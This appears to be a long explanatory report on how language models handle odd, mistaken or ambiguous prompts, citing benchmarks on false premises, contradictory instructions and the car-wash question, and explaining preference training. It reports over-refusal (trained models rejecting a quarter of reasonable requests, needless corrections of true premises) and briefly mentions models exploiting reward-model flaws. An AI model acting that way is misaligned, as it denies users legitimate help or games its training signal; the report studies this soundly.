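One of the eight question types alters familiar puzzles. A classic school problem gives the number of heads and legs in a cage and asks how many chickens and how many rabbits it holds. The altered version asks only how many kinds of animal there are. In another question, two friends run the whole of a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the question asks how far each of them ran. A third question gave a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms, added details about its acceleration and air resistance, and then asked for the car's weight. Claude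 Opus 4 solved an equation and wrongly answered 91 kilograms.

Another type asks flawed questions. In one, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must find the total after 20 days. The right answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, and the model is supposed to point out that none of them is correct.

| Model (English questions) | Overall | Altered puzzles | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
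|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 63.2 | 32.6 | 65.9 |

Claude Opus 4 was good at giving wrong answers on request but usually failed to object to a flawed question, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. The first task requires a model to follow an unusual instruction literally, while the second requires it to reject the choices given. Training a model to follow instructions more literally might therefore improve its score on the first task and lower its score on the second.

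Thinking before answering helped overall. In English, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 and the non-thinking version scored 40.3. But on flawed questions, the thinking version scored only 5.9, while the non-thinking version scored 34.8. The lower score may be related to the way thinking makes many models read "some" more literally, though the two versions also differ in training.

These models date from mid-2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Even then, repeated attempts could overcome some of the failures. When Zhang and colleagues kept the best of 32 attempts at each question, four of the five models they tested this way scored close to 90 or higher.

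### Familiar passages with changed words

Models can also miss a change in a text they are asked to analyse. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. One question quotes a passage from Kant altered to include the word "genome", an anachronism the model should notice. Human experts compared each response with an ideal answer.

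Claude Fable 5 scored highest overall at 72.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.9%. But the 17 models averaged only 25.4% on questions with misleading premises or altered wording, the lowest average of the 27 categories. The category has only 20 questions, and the average includes two base models, trained only to predict text. Even if those two scored zero, the other 15 averaged less than 29%.

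One question presents an argument that moves from a premise about the past to a conclusion about the future. Most models recognised the familiar logical pattern but did not explain the change of tense, and 13 of the 17 received partial credit. Another question rewrites Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot. All 17 models scored zero because none adequately explained how the new style changed the meaning and made the passage a parody. This question requires literary criticism as well as careful reading, so it is weaker evidence that models overlooked the wording. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did react to the passage's familiar theme, treating the text as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offering crisis advice.

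### Noticing a condition and ignoring it

A reasoning model can mention an obstacle in its response and then carry on as if it weren't there. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request included numbers that could prompt the model to do a calculation. The right response was to point out the problem without providing a plan.

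Claude Opus 4.7 did this most often, in 54.8% of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models stayed below 30%. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but helped anyway in 44.0% of cases, and noticed it and declined in only 27.1%. The researchers had kept requests on which a strong model failed, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

They then returned to cases where four of the models had noticed the problem and complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the responses correctly identified the problem. The models had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it when the request looked like an ordinary planning exercise.

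### Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots about wanting to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The software company Opper asked 53 models the question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose driving the first time and only five did so in all ten further attempts. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving. The answer is evidently less obvious than it looks, although people answering an online poll may not read carefully.

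To avoid this mistake, the model has to check whether its answer would achieve the purpose the person stated. Following the words more literally would not fix it, because walking is one of the two options in the question and the person never says that the car has to come along. More guessing would not reliably fix it either, because "walk" already reflects a guess that someone who asks how to cover a short distance cares about convenience.

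A clarifying question would add little, since the person has already explained the purpose of the trip. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, thinks such questions would soon become annoying.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked seven open models about trips to a car wash and a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should not affect the car wash answer, because the car has to be there. But all seven models leaned more towards driving as the distance grew, much as they did for the coffee shop, and the purpose of the trip only changed how strongly they leaned. Six of them switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In the horse and astronaut example, too, good evidence shifts the odds but not far enough to change the answer.

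The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its bias toward driving also grew with distance. It answered the car wash question correctly because its bias toward walking was weak to begin with.

A model could also answer correctly because it always prefers to drive. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp gives the person something they can carry. These results are for models available in July 2026.

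| | Cautious choice when necessary | Cautious choice when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but often acted on one that didn't exist. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters agreed.

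Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says the car-wash question no longer works as a challenge because models have learned it from online discussion. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll, records 36 of 49 model votes for walking, so at least some models had not learned the answer when the poll was taken. Learning one answer also does not stop models from making the same mistake on similar questions. When Li and colleagues asked models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

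### Telling a habit from an inference

Repeating the odd detail can help distinguish a habit from a reasonable inference. Someone who types "the Eiffel Tower in Rome" may have made a slip, so a system might reasonably doubt the prompt once. That doubt should mostly disappear if the person confirms that they want the tower in Rome. In the example of the horse and the astronaut, a second, independent statement of the same request would raise the probability that the person wants the horse on top from 8% to about 89%. If the system still draws the usual scene after that, a possible slip is no longer a plausible explanation.

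Flux.2 Max fails this sort of test, because it drew 10:10 whether the prompt gave the time in digits or described the position of each hand. A correct second attempt is harder to interpret, since repetition could also give the words enough weight to overcome a habit, or the extra text might help for some other reason. Li and colleagues controlled for the effect of extra text by adding either the missing requirement, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, or an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one giving the couch's colour. The requirement improved Llama 4 Scout's answers by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause, which had almost no effect on any model.

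Another test is to ask the model what the person requested. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (Moon, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, in which a model sees a text and picks which of four instructions would produce it. If a model reports that the person wants a clock showing 2:35 and then draws one showing 10:10, it has not inferred a different intention. If it replies that the tower is in Paris and the person may have mixed up the cities, it has at least given a reason for departing from the words. However, the question can draw the model's attention to the odd detail, so a correct report doesn't prove that the model had taken that detail into account earlier.

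Comparing matched prompts can show whether a model has ignored the unusual part of a request, without relying on the model's explanation of its output. *Replace in Translation* (2025) pairs a cat riding a horse with the ordinary scene of a man riding one. If "a horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" produce the same picture, word order has had no effect.

Testing with pairs also reveals remedies that only replace one habit with another. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether a task was feasible made models much better at spotting impossible ones. But every task in their test was impossible, so we can't tell whether the models would also start rejecting possible tasks. Li and colleagues found this kind of side effect when they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was unavailable. Its answers were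 no better when a hidden requirement applied, and it made the cautious choice 31 percentage points more often when none did.

A remedy can also stop working inside a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given a set of reasoning steps. With the same steps inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version and in six of 20 with another.

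## Prompts that contain a mistake

Suppose the teacher asks a chatbot for a note to parents and types, "Children should bring nuts to the picnic, because one pupil has a severe allergy." The word "not" is missing. The chatbot can follow the words as written, correct the mistake silently, correct it and say so, or ask what the teacher meant.

The missing "not" is a *slip*, because the teacher knows what the note should say but typed something else. A *false premise* is an untrue belief that the person holds. Instructions are *contradictory* when no single output can satisfy them all. An instruction can also be clear and possible to follow but still defeat the person's goal, like the shop owner's request for a payment retry that would have charged customers twice.

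| Mistake | Comply as written | Correct silently | Correct and say so | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: the missing "not" | Endangers a child | Right note, no delay | Right note, and the teacher can check it | Safe, but the answer is obvious |
| False premise: a caption for "the first Moon landing in 1968" | Prints the wrong year | Prints 1969 | Prints 1969 and explains why | Little use, since the person believes 1968 is right |
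| Contradiction: a one-page letter of at least 2,000 words | Impossible | Drops one limit, perhaps the important one | Drops one limit, and the person can object | Best if both limits seem important |
| Self-defeating: the payment retry | Charges customers twice | Builds something the owner didn't request | Builds a safe version and explains the risk | Works only if the question explains the risk |

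A wrong date in a prompt could be a slip or a false belief. A model can silently correct a slip, but doing the same with a false belief leaves it in place, and the person may repeat it somewhere else.

### An error or a choice

Genre is one clue to whether "the Eiffel Tower in Rome" is a mistake. The odd location looks deliberate in a novel's dream scene but like a mix-up in a travel itinerary. Context can be stronger evidence. Someone who has been planning a weekend in Paris for the whole conversation has probably typed the wrong city, but someone who adds "looming over the Colosseum" clearly wants Rome.

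As in the backup example, how much harm an error would do and how easily it could be undone determine how sure the system needs to be before it acts. They are not evidence of what the person meant. Odds of four to one are good enough for drawing the tower in Rome, but not for booking a non-refundable hotel there.

### What people do with a faulty instruction

People don't always repair a faulty instruction, which complicates the idea that a system should handle mistakes as a sensible person would. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, showed online participants two sentences with some text between them and asked for a "yes" or "no". The underlying task was to judge whether the first sentence supported the second. The text between them was sometimes irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes, and sometimes misleading.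 The misleading text asked for a different task, and the researchers chose sentences for which the two tasks had opposite answers.

People mostly ignored the irrelevant text and did the evident task. When the text was a complaint about Middle English grammar, they were right 79% of the time, compared with 67% to 83% for the four models. But people followed the misleading instructions. Asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, they answered that question and scored zero on the underlying task. GPT-4 and an older model, T0++, ignored that instruction and scored 100%, although GPT-4 behaved more like people across the full set of misleading instructions.

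The participants had no reason to suspect a mistake, so they were right to obey. The result suggests that people correct an instruction when it makes no sense and otherwise trust it. A sentence that is missing a "not" usually still makes sense, so without the words about the allergy, a human assistant would probably have told the parents to send nuts.

### False premises

Researchers have tested false premises more than most other mistakes. Question sets from 2023, such as FalseQA, CREPE and (QA)², include questions that assume something untrue, to test whether the model's answer points out the error. CREPE uses questions from a Reddit forum, and (QA)² uses real search queries.

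More recent models still miss many false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) used questions built from about 13,000 claims, with wording that ranged from neutral to a demand for a report with citations. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a report. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim, and found that the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning in 57% of them.

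Models seem less likely to object to a false premise when it appears in a request for a piece of writing. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false premises alone and then inside routine tasks. In a typical task, a graduate student asked for 50 words in a particular format, without extra explanations. The table shows how often each model treated the falsehood as fact without hedging.

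| Model | Premise alone | Inside a routine task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The study's headline figures are higher, up to 90%, because a model counts as failing on a premise if it complied in any of up to ten attempts.

The student's background made almost no difference. A length limit alone added 8.9 points on average, and a phrase discouraging extra comment added 10.1. Gemini complied 14.7% of the time when the prompt set no limit, 29.3% when the limit was 50 words, and 39.5% when it was 3,000, so lack of space doesn't explain the effect. Perhaps any precise specification makes a prompt look like a job to complete, where a correction would be out of place.

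Some users go further and tell the model to state everything as fact, without caveats. With this instruction, GPT-5.1's compliance rose from 10.3% to 90.0%. The instruction defeats the user's own goal, since a student who wants text to paste into a thesis presumably also wants it to be true. A model could satisfy both wishes by silently correcting a wrong date, or by putting a warning outside the text. But it can't silently correct a false premise like the 2024 merger of OpenAI and Anthropic, another of the test's examples, because there is no true version to substitute.

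### Correcting people who are right

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false premises also tend to reject more true ones, which may be a reason not to have models check every premise. They judged that only about 13% of a sample of 100 real chatbot questions contained a false premise, a much smaller share than in most test sets.

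On questions built from a database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of false premises and accepted 76.3% of true ones. At those rates, if 1,000 questions each had one premise and 130 of the premises were false, it would catch about 122 of the false premises and wrongly reject about 206 of the 870 true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of the true premises.

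When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% estimate, simply answering the question scored best. But that score treats needless and missed corrections as equally serious. A needless correction about cancer is irritating, whereas a missed one could affect someone's treatment.

Some small models challenge premises too often, and others too rarely. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a Llama model instructed to challenge premises contested 74% of the false ones but also 57% of the sound ones. It wrongly told one user that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model small enough to run on a phone refused only 0.7% of answerable questions but made up answers to 69.1% of questions with a false premise.

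A good correction also does more than reject the question. Foster and colleagues include a question about how one of Othello's speeches shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. The expert's ideal answer points out that Othello has no suspicions yet, and then explains the tenderness the speech expresses.

### Illogical medical requests

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with false premises that they had the knowledge to recognise. Each request treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs, as in "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, and earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

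GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best but rejected only 21. The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. Telling the models they could refuse raised GPT-4o's rejections to 31 and GPT-4's to 32 but hardly affected the Llama models. When the prompt also included a hint to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each rejected 47 requests and gave the right reason. The hint is hard to use because whoever writes it has to know which fact the user will get wrong.

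Training worked more broadly. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical drug requests paired with suitable rejections, and tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. Both also improved on other subjects, such as writers and their pseudonyms.

The trained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests, respectively. The researchers consider this a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. That seems generous, even allowing for the small sample, since a chatbot that refused a quarter of reasonable requests would soon lose its users. Explanations also matter for the illogical requests, because a bare refusal leaves someone mistakenly believing that Tylenol and acetaminophen are different drugs. After training,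 GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79% of its responses to the cancer requests, and Llama did so in 70%.

These are old models, and newer ones may well reject such requests without help.

### Contradictory instructions

No response can satisfy two contradictory instructions, so a model that doesn't mention the conflict has chosen between them without telling the user. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) added conflicts to 100 detailed requests, such as requiring an email to have both exactly five sentences and at least ten. The stronger models were good at spotting the conflicts when asked directly. But when asked to write the text, GPT-4o did so without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned conflicts most often of the six models tested, but only in 45% of cases. In 36% it asked the user what to do, and in 9% it resolved the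 conflict itself and said so.

The researchers then added an instruction to look for conflicts and ask about them.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, before | After | Asked when there was no conflict, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

As with false premises, more vigilance led to more false alarms. He et al. regard asking the user for clarification as the best response to conflicting instructions. For a short email, though, it may be quicker to write five sentences and mention that the request also included an instruction to write ten.

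Models that chose silently tended to follow whichever constraint came later in the prompt. This is a reasonable guess when people correct themselves as they type, but less reliable when someone has pasted together two old sets of instructions.

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in *Silent Arbitration* when they gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller. The models raised a conflict in 96% of responses when asked whether the roles were compatible, but half of their answers to ordinary tasks never mentioned one. Asking directly encourages an objection, so the gap probably overstates how much the models were withholding. More worryingly, 35% of the answers that looked like compromises leaned towards one role, which a user can't easily tell from reading them.

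### When the mistake belongs in the output

If a witness says "the Eiffel Tower in Rome", the court transcript should keep the error. A translation should keep it too, with any doubts in a separate note. Writers who quote someone else's mistake often add "sic" to show that the error was in the original. In all these tasks, the mistake is part of the source, and the user may need to know exactly what it was.

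Historians have strict rules for transcribing mistakes. The *diplomatic* transcriptions in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026), for example, keep the original spelling, punctuation, capitalization and abbreviations. Models that read images often break such rules. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), several of them corrected some misspellings in historical Uruguayan documents and kept others. This is arguably worse than correcting everything, because a historian can't tell whether a correct spelling is the clerk's or the model's. A more conventional program, DocTR, didn't correct the spelling but misread some of the text.

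Expanding an abbreviation can change the meaning. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) describes a system that expanded "dia" to *diaconus* (deacon) when the scribe meant *diabolus* (devil). It also describes models that invented middle names for people whose birth certificates had none.

Some users want a transcript to include every "um", and others want a clean text. *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister and colleagues, 2026) tested whether speech models follow instructions about this. On recordings with hesitations, repetitions and grammatical slips, Phi-4-Multimodal had a word error rate of about 50% by default and 11% with an instruction to keep or remove them. The paper attributes the default result to the model stripping out the hesitations, but few people hesitate on every second word, so something else may have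 gone wrong as well. Instructions barely changed the results of Canary-Qwen, which had learned only ordinary transcription. Instructions can also increase errors. When Qwen3-Omni received a list of names that might occur in a recording, its error rate rose from 5% to 13% because it inserted names that nobody had said.

A model may also treat dialect as error. In African American English, "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks there, as *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) explains. "Correcting" it to "he is walking to school" changes the meaning to something happening now. Adding the missing verb to "She happy", an example from *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), keeps the meaning but misreports how the person spoke. Even a request to repair a transcript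 can lead to such changes. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), a model that was supposed to fix speech-recognition errors also corrected the grammar.

Proofreading is different because the user wants corrections, but only of certain things. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) examines how three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%.

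One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America was not ready. But the models had also received an expert's advice on improving each essay, which gave them a reason to change more than the grammar.

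### Whether to mention a correction

The argument for silent correction is that most slips are trivial, such as typing "teh" for "the", and a user who has to read a note or answer a question about every typo will soon stop paying attention. But some corrections are wrong, and only the user can catch them, so there is also an argument for disclosure.

Suppose a note about a correction takes two seconds to read, and the system's corrections are right 99% of the time. Over 100 corrections, the notes take 200 seconds to read and let the user catch one wrong correction. They are worthwhile if that error would otherwise have wasted more than 200 seconds of the user's time, or a little over three minutes. If the corrections are right 99.9% of the time, the threshold is about 33 minutes. This favours correcting "teh" silently and disclosing nearly any correction that changes a date, a name or a "not".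 The teacher's missing word is easy to guess, but a note about it is still worth two seconds.

The calculation assumes that the user wouldn't notice a wrong correction without help. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, offers some support for this, with language models as the readers. He planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. When the rest of the passage was unchanged, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 altered passages. When the surrounding sentences were reworded, it wrongly approved 60 of 77. The rate of wrong approvals rose for all four models, by 23 to 60 percentage points.

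DeepSeek sometimes noticed the change and approved it anyway, in one case describing a shift from "often" to "always" as minor. A short checklist that mentioned qualifiers and frequency reduced its wrong approvals to one in 78. People may read more carefully than these models, but they face the same problem when they have to find one changed word in a fully reworded page.

Disclosure is therefore most useful when it identifies the exact change. Kaliutau suggests showing the original words next to the edited sentence. When the user will paste the text straight into a document, the system can put this comparison outside the text, so the student with the thesis still gets a clean paragraph. OpenAI has a written rule for suspected mistakes, and a user can also ask for a list of changes.

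## How preference comparisons teach a reading of the prompt

A model learns how to interpret ambiguous prompts partly from preference data. When a judge picks one of two outputs for an ambiguous prompt, the choice also favours one reading of that prompt, even if the judge never noticed the other reading.

### From a choice to a score

OpenAI described the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses supplied 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and then trained the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

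The reward model has to turn choices into scores. It usually does this with the *Bradley-Terry formula*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Equal scores mean a judge is equally likely to choose either output. A gap of 1 means the judge picks the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

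Suppose 100 judges see two pictures for "a bat on a table", one of a club and one of the animal, and 70 choose the club. The scores fit these choices best when the formula gives the club a 70% chance of being chosen, which requires its score to be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The gap doesn't show why the judges were split. If both pictures showed a club and 70 judges thought the first one looked a little better, the gap would also be 0.85.

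### How a majority becomes near certainty

Developers usually don't train for reward alone. They also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, partly so that it doesn't exploit flaws in the reward model. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The penalty coefficient β sets how much that movement costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution to this problem:

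π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

In this formula, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives output y for prompt x, and π* is the probability after ideal training. For the two bat pictures, training multiplies the odds of a club by exp(0.85 / β). If the starting model draws clubs and animals equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

| Penalty coefficient β | Majority reading's share, 60% of judges favour it | Majority reading's share, 70% of judges favour it |
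|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.98% |

InstructGPT used a coefficient of 0.02, which would raise the odds above a billion billion to one. Real training stops long before reaching the ideal solution, so these odds show which way training pushes a model, not how a finished model behaves.

Without the penalty, the ideal solution would be to draw a club every time, even if only 51 of the 100 judges preferred it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this tendency to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty only counteracts the tendency, and it needs careful tuning.

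A coefficient of 1 would preserve the judges' 70/30 split, but it would also preserve their mistakes, because the formula does not distinguish a disagreement about meaning from an error of judgment. If 90% of judges preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, the model could still give the wrong answer one time in ten.

The starting model also matters. If it drew the animal 1,000 times as often as the club, training with β = 0.1 would leave the club only about five times as likely as the animal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that whether the ideal solution is narrower than the range of human responses depends on the reward, the starting model and those responses. It also notes that a popular shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), has the same ideal solution under its assumptions. DPO trains the model on the comparisons without a separate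 reward model.

Near certainty can be a reasonable policy for a system that gets one guess. If 70% of users want the club, always drawing it satisfies 70% of them. Drawing each bat in proportion to its popularity satisfies only 58%, because the system would often draw an animal for someone who wanted a club. Near certainty becomes a problem when the user asks for four pictures and gets four clubs, or when the system should ask a question but no longer gives the other reading enough probability to make asking worthwhile.

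### Judges who did not write the prompt

The people who choose between outputs often have to guess what the user wanted, too. OpenAI's labellers mostly judged responses to customers' prompts. OpenAI told them to infer what the customer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, so some of the most confusing prompts probably produced no comparisons. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that a labeller's idea of the intent could differ from what the user meant.

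The written instructions favour intent over literal wording. They describe a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention, for example by "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." If an instruction is too confusing, the output should ask for clarification and explain why it is confusing. According to the paper, labellers also considered "implicit intentions such as truthfulness". A response to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should therefore reject the premise.

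The instructions also limit how much a model may invent. A polite reply to an email shouldn't claim that the user is free next weekend, because the user didn't say so. But the writer of an email to Socrates has to make up a context.

These published instructions are for OpenAI's final evaluations, where truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. The contractors put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, so the model learned from choices made under different priorities from those OpenAI later used to test it.

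Even with good instructions, a labeller's background can affect which reading seems natural. OpenAI told labellers that "football" shouldn't mean American football and "the president" shouldn't necessarily mean the American one. In a survey that 19 labellers answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

Text-labelling instructions this detailed from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Companies now publish long rules for how their models should behave, but those don't show what the people comparing outputs were told to reward.

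### When judges disagree

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. The annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
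|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The table leaves out disagreements about refusals, and a single disagreement could have several causes. Sorting the disagreements by cause took some judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately.

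Zhang, Wang and colleagues use "underspecified" to mean that the two responses address different valid interpretations of the task. One prompt, for example, was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database software. One response described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In this report's terms, the instruction is ambiguous. Based on the rates in the table, this kind of disagreement affected roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

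Many of the other disagreements are about details the prompt left open. Someone who asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift hasn't said whether the answer should be 53 words long or 356. Training on the majority vote for such a pair of answers teaches the model a default length, even though the annotators never agreed on one.

Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, which removes the disagreement from the reward model's training data. Training on every individual vote didn't solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses could identify the pairs people had disagreed about. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, whether they were trained on the majority's choices or on all the votes.

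The researchers then trained a reward model to predict an average score and a spread for each response. A picture of a club would get a wide spread if some people loved it and others had wanted the animal. This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, a modest improvement, and it predicted people's choices about as well as the ordinary models. A developer could use the spread to find divisive pairs and keep the model from learning a single answer from them.

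Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. In MultiPref, an automatic judge declared a winner about as often when people disagreed about a pair of responses (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). When the researchers had a judge score responses to underspecified prompts, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In another test, a response with a clarifying question lost in five of six cases. That sample is very small, and these judges date from 2024, but a model trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid asking.

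### Why a question loses to an answer

Human judges may have a similar bias. In a standard comparison, the judge sees the conversation so far and two possible next turns, so a confident answer looks finished before a clarifying question has had a chance to help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request.

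Suppose the 100 judges compare a picture of a club with the question "Do you mean the animal or the club?" The picture will probably win, because it's already what 70 of them wanted. If the judges could answer the question and see the resulting picture before voting, the question would win, because all 100 would get the right bat, compared with 70 if the system drew a club immediately.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used this second kind of comparison to train models to answer factual questions. Many of the questions, which came from real Google searches, had several correct answers depending on what the person meant. The method has four steps:

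1. The model proposes clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. Simulated users, each with a different answer in mind, reply to each clarifying question.
3. The model uses each reply to produce a final answer.
4. Each option's score is the share of users who got the answer they had in mind, and a direct answer wins any tie.

The tie rule discourages needless questions.

The researchers tested the method on three small models. The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines the share of expected answers the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

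| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, plus a standard reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, plus labels from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, labels from later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels from later turns beat the standard reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The later turns may not explain all of that advantage, because the new labels also used the known answers to this particular kind of question, while the standard reward model had learned from general conversations.

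The simulated users also already knew the answers they were looking for, so their replies could contain hints that real users usually can't give. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but subtler hints could remain. This may help explain why asking improved scores even on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2.

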